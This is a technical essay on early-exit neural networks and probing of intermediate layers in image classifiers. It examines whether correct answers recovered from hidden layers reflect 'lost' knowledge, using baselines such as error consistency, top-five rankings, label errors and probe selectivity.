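In *Towards Anytime Classification in Early-Exit Architectures by Enforcing Conditional Monotonicity*, Jazbec, Zhang and colleagues (2023) wanted networks that can stop at any moment and return an answer at least as good as the previous one. They distinguish marginal monotonicity, where the average over the test set never gets worse with depth, from conditional monotonicity, where no single image gets worse. Conditional monotonicity implies marginal monotonicity, but a network can improve on average while getting worse on some images.

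Jazbec and colleagues mainly tested MSDNet, a convolutional network designed for early exits. It is trained on all exits at once, and many direct connections between its layers keep the early classifiers from harming the later ones. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy rises at every exit. Yet for about a quarter of the test images, the probability of the correct class falls by at least 0.5 between one exit and a later one. For one of the ten randomly chosen images they plot, the probability of the correct class is about 75% at the second exit and almost zero by the fourth. It rises to about 80% at the fifth and sixth, then falls to almost zero again at the last.

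They also counted how often the prediction itself went from right to wrong. The first two rows below are their figures, and the other two follow from those figures.

| Share of test images (MSDNet) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at one exit, wrong at a later one | 8.2% | 29.2% | 15.1% |
| Wrong at every exit | 3.6% | 12.6% | 20.4% |
| Cumulative accuracy | 96.4% | 87.4% | 79.6% |
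| Upper limit on the share of final errors that an earlier exit had right | 69% | 70% | 43% |

The first row gives only an upper bound on the rate of destructive overthinking, because it includes images that a later exit gets right again, like the one in the fourth row of the ten-image example. On ImageNet, the final classifier misclassifies at most 15.1% of the images after an earlier exit got them right. Adding the 20.4% that no exit got right would give an error rate of 35.5%, and 43% of those errors would be images that an earlier exit got right. If the final error rate is lower, this share is lower too.

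The ImageNet column covers 1,000 classes, while the other measurements cover at most 200. But MSDNet is trained to predict the right class at every exit, so the figures do not measure how often an ordinary classifier predicts the right class at an intermediate layer and a wrong one at the last layer. They do show that this happens even in a network trained that way. Jazbec and colleagues saw the same lack of conditional monotonicity in two variants of MSDNet with different training procedures.

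They also show that a smaller gap need not mean a better network. A network whose early exits were never right would have a gap of zero. Their remedy sets negative scores to zero and multiplies the scores from all the exits so far, so a class that any exit rules out is unlikely to be predicted later. On CIFAR-100, the share of images that go from right to wrong fell from 29.2% to 12.8%, but the share that no exit gets right rose from 12.6% to 16.4%. They found that most of the reduction in the gap used by Kaya and colleagues came from lower cumulative accuracy, and only a little from better final predictions.

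Püttschneider, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Optimal Control Foundation of Early Exits*, explain mathematically why joint training produces good early exits. They study residual networks whose training minimizes the final loss plus γ times the loss at each exit, where γ is at most 1. The loss is the average over the training images of minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. They assume that some network of unlimited depth could bring the loss at exit k below βρᵏ, with β positive and ρ less than 1, so that the achievable loss shrinks by a constant factor per block. A trained network that comes within δ of the best possible total then has a total of at most

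J = γβ/(1 − ρ) + β + δ,

however deep it is. Every exit with a loss above some level ε adds at least γε to the total, so no more than J/(γε) exits can be above it.

With invented values of β = 2, ρ = 0.8, γ = 0.5 and δ = 0, J is 7 and at most 28 exits can have a loss above 0.5, so in a network with 100 exits, at least 72 must have a loss of 0.5 or less. Joint training therefore forces most exits of a very deep network to fit the training images well, which is a good reason not to assume that the network would have produced their correct answers without it. Püttschneider and colleagues present the result as an explanation of why overthinking can be avoided. However, the bound applies to average loss on training images, and it limits the number of poor exits, not their positions. A single test image can still be classified correctly at one exit and incorrectly at the last.

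A brief search found no 2025 or 2026 measurements of the rate of destructive overthinking in a modern convolutional network, frozen or jointly trained. The rates above for frozen networks come from VGG-16 and ResNet-56, on images of 64 by 64 pixels or smaller. Measuring the rate in a current ImageNet classifier would require only a set of probes and a record of which images each probe classifies correctly.

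## How much of the recovery needs no hidden knowledge to explain it?

For 39% of the images that VGG-16's final classifier got wrong, at least one of six internal classifiers was right. Some of these recoveries would appear even if the network had no hidden knowledge, meaning answers in its layers that its output did not express. Three other explanations each need a separate control: two classifiers rarely make exactly the same mistakes, the output often ranks the correct class just below the one it chose, and some labels are wrong or name only one of several objects in the image.

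### Selecting the failures

Studies of recovery look only at images that the final classifier got wrong, so its accuracy on them is zero by definition and no other readout can do worse. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a random guess would be right about a tenth of the time, and six independent guesses would include the correct class 47% of the time (1 − 0.9⁶). The six internal classifiers recovered roughly 53% of the errors. That is much less impressive beside the 47%, although internal classifiers don't guess at random, so the comparison doesn't show that most of the recovery was luck. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, six random guesses would include the correct class only 3% of the time, so guessing can't explain the 39% of errors recovered there.

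To judge a readout fairly, we also need its results on the images that the final classifier got right. Here is an invented case with 1,000 images:

| | Readout right | Readout wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final classifier right | 440 | 160 | 600 |
| Final classifier wrong | 60 | 340 | 400 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The readout correctly classifies 60 of the 400 images that the output gets wrong (15%), but it misclassifies 160 of the 600 that the output gets right (27%). It is therefore a weaker classifier than the output, and its mistakes are partly different. The second row of the table shows only the answers it recovers. If an oracle picked the correct answer whenever either classifier had it, 660 of the 1,000 images would be right, so the pair's cumulative accuracy is 66%.

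As between one layer and the next, gains minus losses equal the difference in accuracy, here 60 − 160 = −100 images. Kaya and colleagues don't report how many successes each internal classifier loses, but we can work out the balance from the accuracies of their frozen networks on Tiny ImageNet:

| Network | Final classifier | Best internal classifier | Recovered minus lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 58.6% | 59.3% | +0.7 points |
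| MobileNet | 59.3% | 58.3% | −1.0 points |
| ResNet-56 | 53.9% | 50.1% | −3.8 points |
| Wide ResNet | 60.3% | 54.6% | −5.7 points |

In three of the four networks, even the best internal classifier loses more images than it recovers. In VGG-16, it recovers about 70 more images in 10,000 than it loses.

### What a second network would recover

A good baseline is a separately trained network that is as accurate as the readout. It doesn't use the first network's layers, so its successes aren't evidence of what those layers contain. If it correctly classifies as many of the first network's errors as the readout does, a second attempt at the same images is enough to explain the recovery. The layer may still contain evidence for the correct class, but we would have no reason to think that the first network identified that class and then lost the information in later layers.

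We can estimate this baseline from research on how far networks share their errors. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency. It starts with the share of images on which two classifiers are both right or both wrong, c_obs. It then compares this with the share we would expect if their errors were independent. For accuracies p₁ and p₂, that share is

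c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂),

and error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

A κ of 1 means the two classifiers fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means their failures overlap only as much as they would by chance. In the invented case, the classifiers are both right or both wrong on 780 of the 1,000 images, so c_obs is 0.78. With accuracies of 60% and 50%, c_exp is 0.50, which gives a κ of 0.56.

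If two classifiers have the same accuracy p, each correctly classifies a fraction (1 − κ) × p of the images the other misclassifies. If their errors are independent, κ is 0 and the fraction is p, because the images one misclassifies are no harder than average for the other. The more their errors overlap, the higher κ is and the smaller this fraction becomes.

Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, trained variants of ResNet-18, a small residual network, on ImageNet, usually changing one thing at a time, such as the architecture, the initial weights or the order of the training images. The networks had a mean accuracy of 69%, and κ was around 0.7 regardless of the change. Each network would therefore correctly classify about 21% of the images another got wrong (0.3 × 0.69).

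Meding and colleagues also found that changing the architecture made hardly more difference than small random variations in how the hardware does arithmetic. So training the same network again could correct about a fifth of its errors.

Other measurements point to a similar range, though they don't match exactly:

- Geirhos and colleagues tested networks mainly on altered images, with 16 broad categories. The most similar pair had a κ of 0.793 on line drawings, so even these two networks made some different mistakes.
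- Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet models in 2,145 pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, against the 62% that independent errors would give. These averages correspond to a κ of about 0.6.
- Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, used the same 66 models to count the images that the weaker model of a pair got right and the stronger one got wrong. This was less than 9% of all images for every pair, and less than 5% for 76% of the pairs. If the stronger model has an error rate of 25%, a share of 5% would be a fifth of its errors.

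Networks with less similar training can recover more of each other's errors. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared 82 models and found that their errors overlapped less as their training methods diverged, and least when the models were trained on different data. They combined a ResNet-50 that was right on 76.5% of ImageNet images with ALIGN, a model trained on other data that scored 75.5%. Without an oracle to choose between them, the two together reached 83.4%, a net gain equal to 29% of ResNet-50's errors. An internal classifier normally learns from the same images and labels as the final classifier, so it is more comparable to a new copy of the same network than to a model like ALIGN.

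The sixth internal classifier in VGG-16 had almost the same accuracy as the final classifier, so we can roughly compare it with a separate network of that accuracy. If κ were also 0.7 on Tiny ImageNet, the separate network would be right and VGG-16 wrong on about 7% of all images. From the published figures, we can tell only that the sixth classifier was right and the final classifier wrong on at least 4%. This is compatible with the 7% baseline, but the true figure could also be higher than 7%.

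The baseline is more sensitive to κ when the readout is much weaker than the final classifier. In the invented case, a separate network with the readout's accuracy of 50% would recover 25 of the 400 errors if κ were 0.7, but 50 if κ were 0.6. The readout recovers 60, which is more than twice the first baseline but only 10 more than the second. A typical κ from other experiments is therefore not precise enough, and researchers need to measure the baseline with a real network of matching accuracy.

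Using several readouts raises the baseline further. All 13 networks in Meding and colleagues' comparison misclassified the same 14.3% of the images. The average network misclassified 31%, so at least one of the other twelve was right on the remaining 16.7%, or 54% of its errors. This share was 58% for the least accurate network and 50% for the most accurate. A figure as large as VGG-16's 39% can therefore arise without reading any intermediate layers, though the 39% came from six classifiers, not twelve, and on a different dataset. A proper comparison would need six separate networks, each matched in accuracy to one of the internal classifiers.

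Meding and colleagues' data also suggest that some of the recovered errors are due to chance. All 13 networks were right on 48.2% of the images, and they differed on 37.5%. When Meding and colleagues tested the networks only on images of this intermediate kind, κ often fell close to zero. Part of that fall is automatic, because they had removed the images on which the networks were all right or all wrong. Still, chance seems to largely determine which network fails on many of the remaining images. When researchers select one network's failures, they therefore collect images on which that network was unlucky, and another classifier will often do better on them.

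Another baseline, a readout on raw pixels, shows how much of a result needs no network. It hardly matters for full recovery on ImageNet, where Alain and Bengio's linear probe on raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time, but it matters more for pairwise tests. Dharmaretnam ran the 2 vs. 2 test on raw pixels and found that the networks' first layers scored only 7% to 10% higher. If these are percentage points, the pixels scored about 55% to 58%, compared with 65% for the first block of VGG-16 and 50% for guessing. Dharmaretnam doesn't report a pixel baseline for the 1 vs. 2 test, which the claim about misclassified images depends on.

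### Answers just below the top

VGG-16 ranks the correct class second to fifth for two thirds of its errors on ImageNet. An oracle that picked the correct class whenever it was among the final classifier's top five would raise accuracy from 71.9% to 90.7%, a gain of almost 19 points. The oracle that chose among the seven classifiers in Kaya and colleagues' VGG-16 gained 16 points on Tiny ImageNet.

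These figures come from different datasets, but they suggest a fairer way to assess cumulative accuracy. Seven classifiers can predict up to seven different classes for an image, so we should compare them with the same number of the final classifier's top-ranked classes. For example, if the seven predictions for a photograph include three different classes, we would check whether the correct class is among the final classifier's top three. Internal classifiers add something only if the predictions include the correct class more often than these top-ranked classes do.

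| Where the other answers come from | Images | Share of errors for which one of them is right |
|---|---|---|
| One separate network, estimated from Meding and colleagues | ImageNet | 21% |
| Twelve separate networks, calculated from Meding and colleagues | ImageNet | 54% |
| Six internal classifiers in VGG-16, Kaya and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet | 39% |
| 27 exits in ResNet-56, Wołczyk and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet | About 57% |
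| VGG-16's own second to fifth choices | ImageNet | 67% |

The output's ranking is even more important for a two-way test such as 1 vs. 2. The final classifier scores zero on this test because researchers chose only images on which it fails, so the score doesn't show how narrowly it failed.

Dharmaretnam describes a photograph of a catamaran misclassified as "trimaran" and one of a swing misclassified as "prison". To use invented figures, the network might give "trimaran" a probability of 0.41 and "catamaran" 0.39 for the first photograph, but give "prison" 0.90 and rank "swing" 300th for the second. If an intermediate layer ranked the correct class above the predicted one in both cases, the test would count them as equal passes. But the first output already contained nearly all the evidence for "catamaran", and a tiny change in the weights could have reversed the order. Only in the second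 case would the layer give a high rank to a class that the output had almost ruled out.

The output would also do well on a two-way test that replaced the predicted class with a wrong class drawn at random from the other 998. In the two thirds of errors where VGG-16's top five includes the correct class, that class would nearly always outrank the random one. If it also outranked the random class in half of the remaining errors, the output would pass the test for about 83% of its errors. So the output can contain a great deal of evidence for the correct class and still score zero on the test that researchers apply to the layers.

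In the 36-image test, about 24 images had to pass for a layer to reach significance. If the 36 errors were typical of VGG-16, the network's output also had the correct class in its top five for about 24 of them. These may not be the same images, and Dharmaretnam and Fyshe did not check how far the two groups overlap. The simplest check would be to report the passes separately for each rank the output gave the correct class.

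The internal classifiers' probabilities also suggest that many recoveries are narrowly decided. Kaya and colleagues found that when an internal classifier was right and the final classifier wrong, the internal classifier gave the correct class an average probability of only about 0.3, compared with about 0.6 for other correct predictions. A class can rank first with a probability of 0.3 when the rest is spread over many others, and a slightly different readout might well have ranked another class first.

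### When the label is the problem

One photograph in Dharmaretnam's thesis shows a wheelbarrow and a shovel. Its label is "wheelbarrow", but the network predicted "shovel", with "wheelbarrow" among its top five predictions. Another photograph, labelled "washer", shows a washing machine and a tabby cat. The network predicted "tabby", again with the label in its top five. ImageNet counts both predictions as errors, although a person would accept either.

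If the readout from an intermediate layer predicts "washer" for the second photograph, the readout and the final classifier are labelling different objects, as with the Pomeranian and its ball. If the photograph's label had been "tabby", the same outputs would have counted as correct for the final classifier and wrong for the readout.

The 1 vs. 2 test separates "wheelbarrow" from "shovel" as poorly as it separates "catamaran" from "trimaran". But "washer" and "tabby" are far apart in meaning, so an image that shows both can easily pass. The test is therefore especially likely to count a recovery when a photograph contains two unrelated objects.

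Dharmaretnam used such photographs to explain the result for VGG-16's fully connected layers, but the thesis gives no count of them. It is unclear whether VGG-16 made the washer mistake, because the text attributes it to VGG-16 but the caption names one of the other two networks. The 2021 article by Dharmaretnam and colleagues has the same discrepancy.

Kaya and colleagues suspected something similar about the 46 images that only the first internal classifier got right. They suggest that these images contain confusing elements, which sometimes belong to more than one class. In their view, the first classifier recognizes the most prominent object while later layers pick up finer details. They do not report having anyone relabel the images.

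Some ImageNet classes also overlap by definition. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) gives the example of "tusker", which means any animal with tusks and so includes every animal in the class "African elephant". If the label is "African elephant" and the network outputs "tusker", the output is true but counts as an error. If an intermediate layer's readout is "African elephant", that layer then appears to have recovered the correct class, but its readout and the network's output may differ only in which name they give the same animal. The paper also notes that more accurate models make fewer of these errors because they use biases in the labelling to pick the expected name. A classifier can therefore gain accuracy without getting better at recognizing what is in a picture.

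Other labels are wrong, so a readout that "recovers" the labelled class favours something that isn't in the photograph. Meding and colleagues cite an estimate that around 6% of ImageNet's validation images have label errors. Even if VGG-16 misclassified all of these images, they would account for only about 21% of its errors.

The share is likely to be larger for better models, which make fewer real mistakes. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed by hand every remaining mistake of a few top models. They used a part of ImageNet that can accept several labels for an image, on which the best models reach 97% accuracy. Nearly half of the supposed mistakes were not mistakes, even though the extra labels had already removed some such cases. Human reviewers found 40% of the mistakes obviously wrong.

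We can't apply that proportion to VGG-16, which misclassifies 28% of the ordinary validation set. Meding and colleagues also found that label errors had only a minor effect on the number of images that every network got wrong. Bad labels therefore can't explain most failures of an older network. They could still explain a larger share of the recoveries than of the failures, because two readouts are likely to disagree on a photograph with two valid answers. To find out, we would need annotators to list every class that fits each recovered image.

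### After all three controls

The controls would exclude most of the roughly 14,000 validation images that VGG-16 misclassifies. About 9,400 have the correct class in the top five, which leaves about 4,700. Annotators would then remove images whose label is wrong or whose predicted class is also a fair answer. Researchers would compare the readout with a separately trained network of equal accuracy on the remaining images.

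That network would probably recover much less than a fifth of these images, because they are harder than the average error. All the networks in Meding and colleagues' comparison misclassified the same 14.3% of the validation set, about 7,150 images, and many of VGG-16's worst errors are probably among them. The controls would therefore lower the baseline as well as the number of recoveries. If a readout recovered 300 of 4,000 such images and the separate network recovered 150, the difference would be far too large to attribute to chance. It would show that the layer favours the correct class in a way that neither the output's ranking nor the separate network can match.

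However, dropping every image with the correct class in the top five may be too strict. A layer might give the correct class a probability of 0.95 while the output ranks it second with 0.05, which would be a striking difference. It would be better to keep these images and compare the layer with both the output and the separate network at each rank.

The main text of Kaya and colleagues' paper includes none of the three controls. Dharmaretnam noticed the problems with rankings and labels, but discussed them only for a few hand-picked photographs. Dharmaretnam also tested ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, but studied each network's own misclassifications, not VGG-16's. Running the 1 vs. 2 test on ResNet-50's layers with the images VGG-16 misclassified would have been a useful control for selection. If ResNet-50's layers had also favoured the correct class, the result for VGG-16 could have come from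 the photographs rather than from anything VGG-16 had lost.

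## Has the probe found the answer or learned the task itself?

A probe trained on labelled images can predict classes that the network never computed. Alain and Bengio trained a linear probe on the raw pixels of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and it misclassified only about 8% of the test images. No network had processed those pixels, so the probe itself had learned to recognize digits. A probe on an intermediate layer can likewise learn to classify images from that layer's activations. If it then predicts the correct class for an image that the final classifier got wrong, the correct prediction may come from the probe's own training rather than from the network.

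Comparing the probe with a separately trained network shows how many errors any second attempt would correct, but not how much of the probe's success comes from the layer and how much from the probe's own training. Most research on this question has been done on language models, and only some of its methods carry over to images.

### A task the probe can only memorize

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn by memorizing. They used ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers. Their probes used each word's list to assign the word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb.

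They then built a control task. Each distinct word got a random tag and kept it wherever it occurred, so "ran" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn these tags only by identifying the word and memorizing the tag that goes with it. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the difference between the two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

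| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With an extra layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| With an extra layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large extra layer improves accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the random task, so the larger probe's accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes but didn't reliably help. On the harder task of identifying the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one large extra layer did slightly better with random answers (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%).

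Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe uses their identity as a shortcut. Similarly, an earlier layer of an image network might make a shortcut, such as a typical background, easier for a probe to use without containing better evidence for the object.

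We can't apply the control task directly to photographs. Barez and colleagues describe it as assigning random labels to inputs, but it works only because words recur. A probe can memorize a word's tag in training and reuse it in testing, whereas each photograph occurs once. If every photograph had a random class, no probe could beat chance on new ones, and selectivity would be accuracy minus chance. Swapping the names of whole classes wouldn't help either, because a probe with separate weights for each class would learn to label lions "toaster" as easily as "lion".

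Recent work on language models offers a more promising design. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden representations from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed when copied ("patched") into another run. Representations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the success labels among representations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

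For misclassified images, a probe could rely on the predicted class instead of position. If a network often mistakes catamarans for trimarans, a probe trained on its errors could learn to answer "catamaran" whenever the representation indicates "trimaran". It would recover many correct classes without detecting anything specific to the image. To test for this, we could train a second probe after shuffling the correct-class labels among training images that share a predicted class. The first probe's accuracy would be evidence of image-specific information only to the extent that it exceeded the second's.

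Researchers also disagree about what low selectivity means. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on a control task. A representation that already identifies the word contributes to that success, because the probe then only has to attach a tag to the word.

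### Probes on untrained networks

Another control keeps the same probe but gives the network random weights. Hewitt and Liang did this with an untrained network on top of ELMo's word-level representations. A linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy, compared with 97.2% and 96.6% on the two trained layers, so training those layers added less than one percentage point.

Alain and Bengio did the same for images with a small convolutional network. Before they trained it, their probes' error fell from 8% on the pixels to 2% in its random layers. The biggest improvement came from the first step that replaces negative numbers with zero. Random filters followed by this step produce many new combinations of the pixels, some of which happen to help a linear probe.

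An untrained network's predictions are little better than guesses, so it misclassifies roughly 90% of images of the ten digits. A probe with an error of 2% would recover the correct class of nearly all of those images, which meets the definition of full recovery even though the network has never had any information about which digit is which. Full recovery by a trained probe is therefore evidence of hidden knowledge only if it exceeds what the same probe recovers from an untrained copy of the network.

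MNIST is an unusually easy dataset, and random layers would probably help a probe much less on ImageNet. The baseline is still worth measuring because it takes little work to attach the same probes to an untrained copy of the network and count how many of the trained network's errors they correct.

A recent study suggests that no standard correction will work across architectures. In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) compared trained and random filters in nine ImageNet networks, including VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They tried to reconstruct small patches of a layer's input from its output, and measured the share of each patch's variance they recovered. Whether trained filters preserved more or less than random ones depended on the architecture.

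Their target was the layer's input, so the results don't show how well a probe could predict the class. But their approach to probe size would suit class probes too, because a result that holds for several sizes of probe is less likely to be an artefact of one of them. They started with a linear readout, then added larger and larger extra layers. The larger readouts recovered more wherever the layer had compressed its input, but the direction of the difference between trained and random filters stayed the same in 18 of 20 cases.

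### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the choice between finding the answer and learning the task. In their view, probing should estimate how much information a representation R contains about a property T, and a probe q gives a lower limit:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before we look at the representation, and H_q(T | R), the probe's average loss, is the uncertainty that remains when we use the probe. For English parts of speech, Pimentel and colleagues put the initial uncertainty at 3.61 bits. Their best probe on BERT, another language model, left 0.23 bits, so BERT's representations contain at least 3.38 bits of information about part of speech. A weaker probe that left 0.50 bits would have established only 3.11. The strongest probe gives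 the estimate closest to the true amount, so they see no reason to weaken it or penalize it for memorizing.

However, they also show that if BERT gives every sentence a different representation, one could in principle reconstruct the sentence from it. The representation then contains exactly as much information as the sentence, so a perfect probe would reveal something about language but nothing about BERT.

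The argument for strong probes also applies to images. Unless a layer gives two photographs identical activations, a perfect probe could read the class from that layer as well as from the pixels. It would recover the correct class for the same misclassified images at every layer, so it couldn't show where the network went wrong. This is a reason to limit the probe when studying what a particular layer contributes.

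Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers use simple probes because they care how easily information can be extracted, and they call for a more rigorous definition of ease of extraction. Counting the probe's layers isn't enough, because a single extra layer can approximate almost any function if it is wide enough.

For image classifiers, a linear probe is the better default because the final classifier is also linear. If the probe predicts the correct class, the evidence is in a form that a classifier of the same type could use. However, a linear probe can miss evidence that the next, nonlinear layers could still extract.

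### Measuring the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how difficult it is for a probe to extract the labels as well as how accurately it predicts them. They imagine a sender who knows the labels and a receiver who has only the hidden representations. The sender transmits the labels in as few bits as possible, and the number of bits is the description length.

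Suppose there are 1,000 photographs from ten equally common classes. The sender first sends 100 labels at log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits each, or 332 bits. Both sides then train the same probe on those 100 images. If the probe gives every correct class a probability of 0.5, each of the other 900 labels takes −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit, for a total of 1,232 bits. If a probe on another layer gives them a probability of 0.25, each label takes 2 bits and the total is 2,132. Probes on the two layers might be equally accurate after training on all 1,000 images, but the classes are easier to learn from the first layer. Voita and Titov repeat the training on growing portions of the data, starting with 0.1%.

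They applied this to ELMo, using the same real and random tags as Hewitt and Liang:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word level | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

At the word level, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but it needed far more data. Of the ten probe designs Voita and Titov tried at this level, accuracy would have been misleading for eight, while the description length was shorter for the real tags for all ten. Description length also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. In another part-of-speech test, first-layer accuracy was 97.8% for the trained network and 95.7% for the untrained one,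 while the description lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits.

The method needs only labels and representations, so it should work for images. Voita and Titov also tested a second way of calculating the length, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights. The two methods agreed on language data, but Voita and Titov note that earlier work on MNIST and CIFAR-10 found the second much less efficient. The version that trains the probe on growing portions of the data therefore looks safer for images. Its main drawback here is that it gives one total for the whole dataset, which for an accurate network consists mostly of correctly classified images.

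### Usable information in a single image

Usable information can be broken down by image. Xu and colleagues define it for a family V of permitted predictors, for example all linear probes. H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can achieve when predicting the class Y without seeing the input, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average loss with the input X. Usable information is the improvement:

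I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If the family includes every possible function, this is the ordinary mutual information. If the family is restricted, processing can raise it. For example, take two numbers that are each 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally common. The class is A if the numbers are equal and B if they differ. A linear probe can't do better than giving each class a probability of 0.5, so the usable information is zero.

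We can now add a layer that computes x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ and replaces negative values with zero. The two results sum to 0 for every A and 1 for every B. A linear probe can separate these perfectly, so the usable information is now 1 bit, the most that two equally common classes allow. The layer's output is still completely determined by x₁ and x₂.

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, introduced a score for a single example x with label y:

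PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y).

Here g′ is the family's best predictor when given the input, g is its best predictor without the input, and each term uses the probability that the predictor gives to the label. The usable information is the average score over all examples.

Suppose a network with 1,000 equally common classes classifies a photograph of a lion as "leopard". Without the image, the best prediction gives "lion" a probability of 0.001. A linear probe on an intermediate layer gives "lion" 0.30 and ranks it first, while the final classifier gives it 0.04. For a second photograph, of a swing that the network classifies as "prison", the final classifier gives the correct class only 0.0002.

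| Readout | Probability of correct class | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion, intermediate probe | 0.30 | −1.74 + 9.97 | 8.2 bits |
| Lion, final classifier | 0.04 | −4.64 + 9.97 | 5.3 bits |
| Swing, final classifier | 0.0002 | −12.29 + 9.97 | −2.3 bits |

For the lion, the evidence for the correct class fell by 2.9 bits between the intermediate probe and the output. The output still contained 5.3 bits of it, although the prediction was wrong. For the swing, the score is negative, so a prediction made without the photograph would have given the correct class a higher probability. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that some of the lowest-scoring examples in a dataset of sentences had wrong labels, so a strongly negative score is also a reason to check the label.

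In their text datasets, which have two or three classes, predictions typically became wrong below about 0.5 bits. This threshold doesn't apply to ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. If a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51, the image is misclassified even though its score is almost 9 bits. The difference between the scores of two readouts of the same image is more informative than either score alone.

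The scores also depend on the predictor. Scores from different language models had correlations above 0.80 on one dataset of sentence pairs, but between 0.40 and 0.65 on a dataset of grammatical judgements. A difference of 2.9 bits on one photograph could therefore be partly due to how a particular probe's training turned out. Averaging over several probes would reduce this effect.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also warn that the average score over a subset is not that subset's usable information, because the predictor was optimized for the whole dataset. When studying misclassified images, we usually want a probe fitted to the whole dataset. A probe fitted only to the errors would measure something different and could exploit patterns in which classes the network usually confuses.

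### Readouts with little or no training

If the worry is that training teaches the probe the task, we can use a readout with less training or none. Choosing the class with the nearest average representation requires only the averages. For a representation h and a class average μ, the squared distance is

|h − μ|² = |h|² − 2h·μ + |μ|².

The first term is the same for every class, so the nearest average is the one with the highest value of h·μ − |μ|²/2. This is a linear classifier that uses each class's average as that class's weights. In the earlier example, with the image at (1.0, 0.8), class A scores 0.78 and class B scores 0.42.

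The rule has the same form as a linear probe, but its weights aren't trained to reduce errors. It can't learn to ignore numbers that vary a lot for irrelevant reasons, or to rely on a small difference that happens to separate two classes. Recovering the correct class this way is therefore stronger evidence about the layer than the same result from a trained probe. But the rule can also miss information that a trained probe would find, so its failures are weaker evidence that the layer lacks that information.

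Choosing the class of the most similar training images also involves no fitted weights, but it can still be a powerful readout because it keeps every training image and can draw very irregular boundaries between classes. Pimentel and colleagues point out that the best solution to Hewitt and Liang's control task likewise has no learned parameters and just looks up the tag stored for each word. Nearest-neighbour readouts therefore need the same baselines as trained probes, such as the same search on raw pixels or in an untrained network.

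A third option is to apply the network's own final classifier at an earlier point. Residual networks allow this within a stage, where all blocks produce maps of the same size. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017) tried it with several networks on CIFAR-10 in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*. In a ResNet-110, which had 54 blocks in three stages, they applied the classifier after each of the 18 blocks in the last stage. Accuracy rose very gradually from block to block.

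They explain why the classifier works there at all. If a block adds a small adjustment F to a representation h, the loss changes by approximately

L(h + F) − L(h) ≈ F · ∂L/∂h.

Training lowers the loss, so it encourages each F to point against the gradient ∂L/∂h. The later blocks then make small corrections to a representation that the final classifier can already partly decode. Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the angle between F and the gradient and found that, as expected, F points against the gradient on average in every block, most strongly in the later ones.

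They also looked at borderline images, for which a probability change of less than 10 percentage points would move the prediction to or from the correct class. Over the last five blocks, the next block corrected a considerable share of these images, while overall accuracy hardly changed. So at least in this part of the network, the final classifier's answer changes mainly when it was nearly undecided. This fits Kaya and colleagues' finding that the correct classes the final classifier went on to miss had a low average probability, about 0.3.

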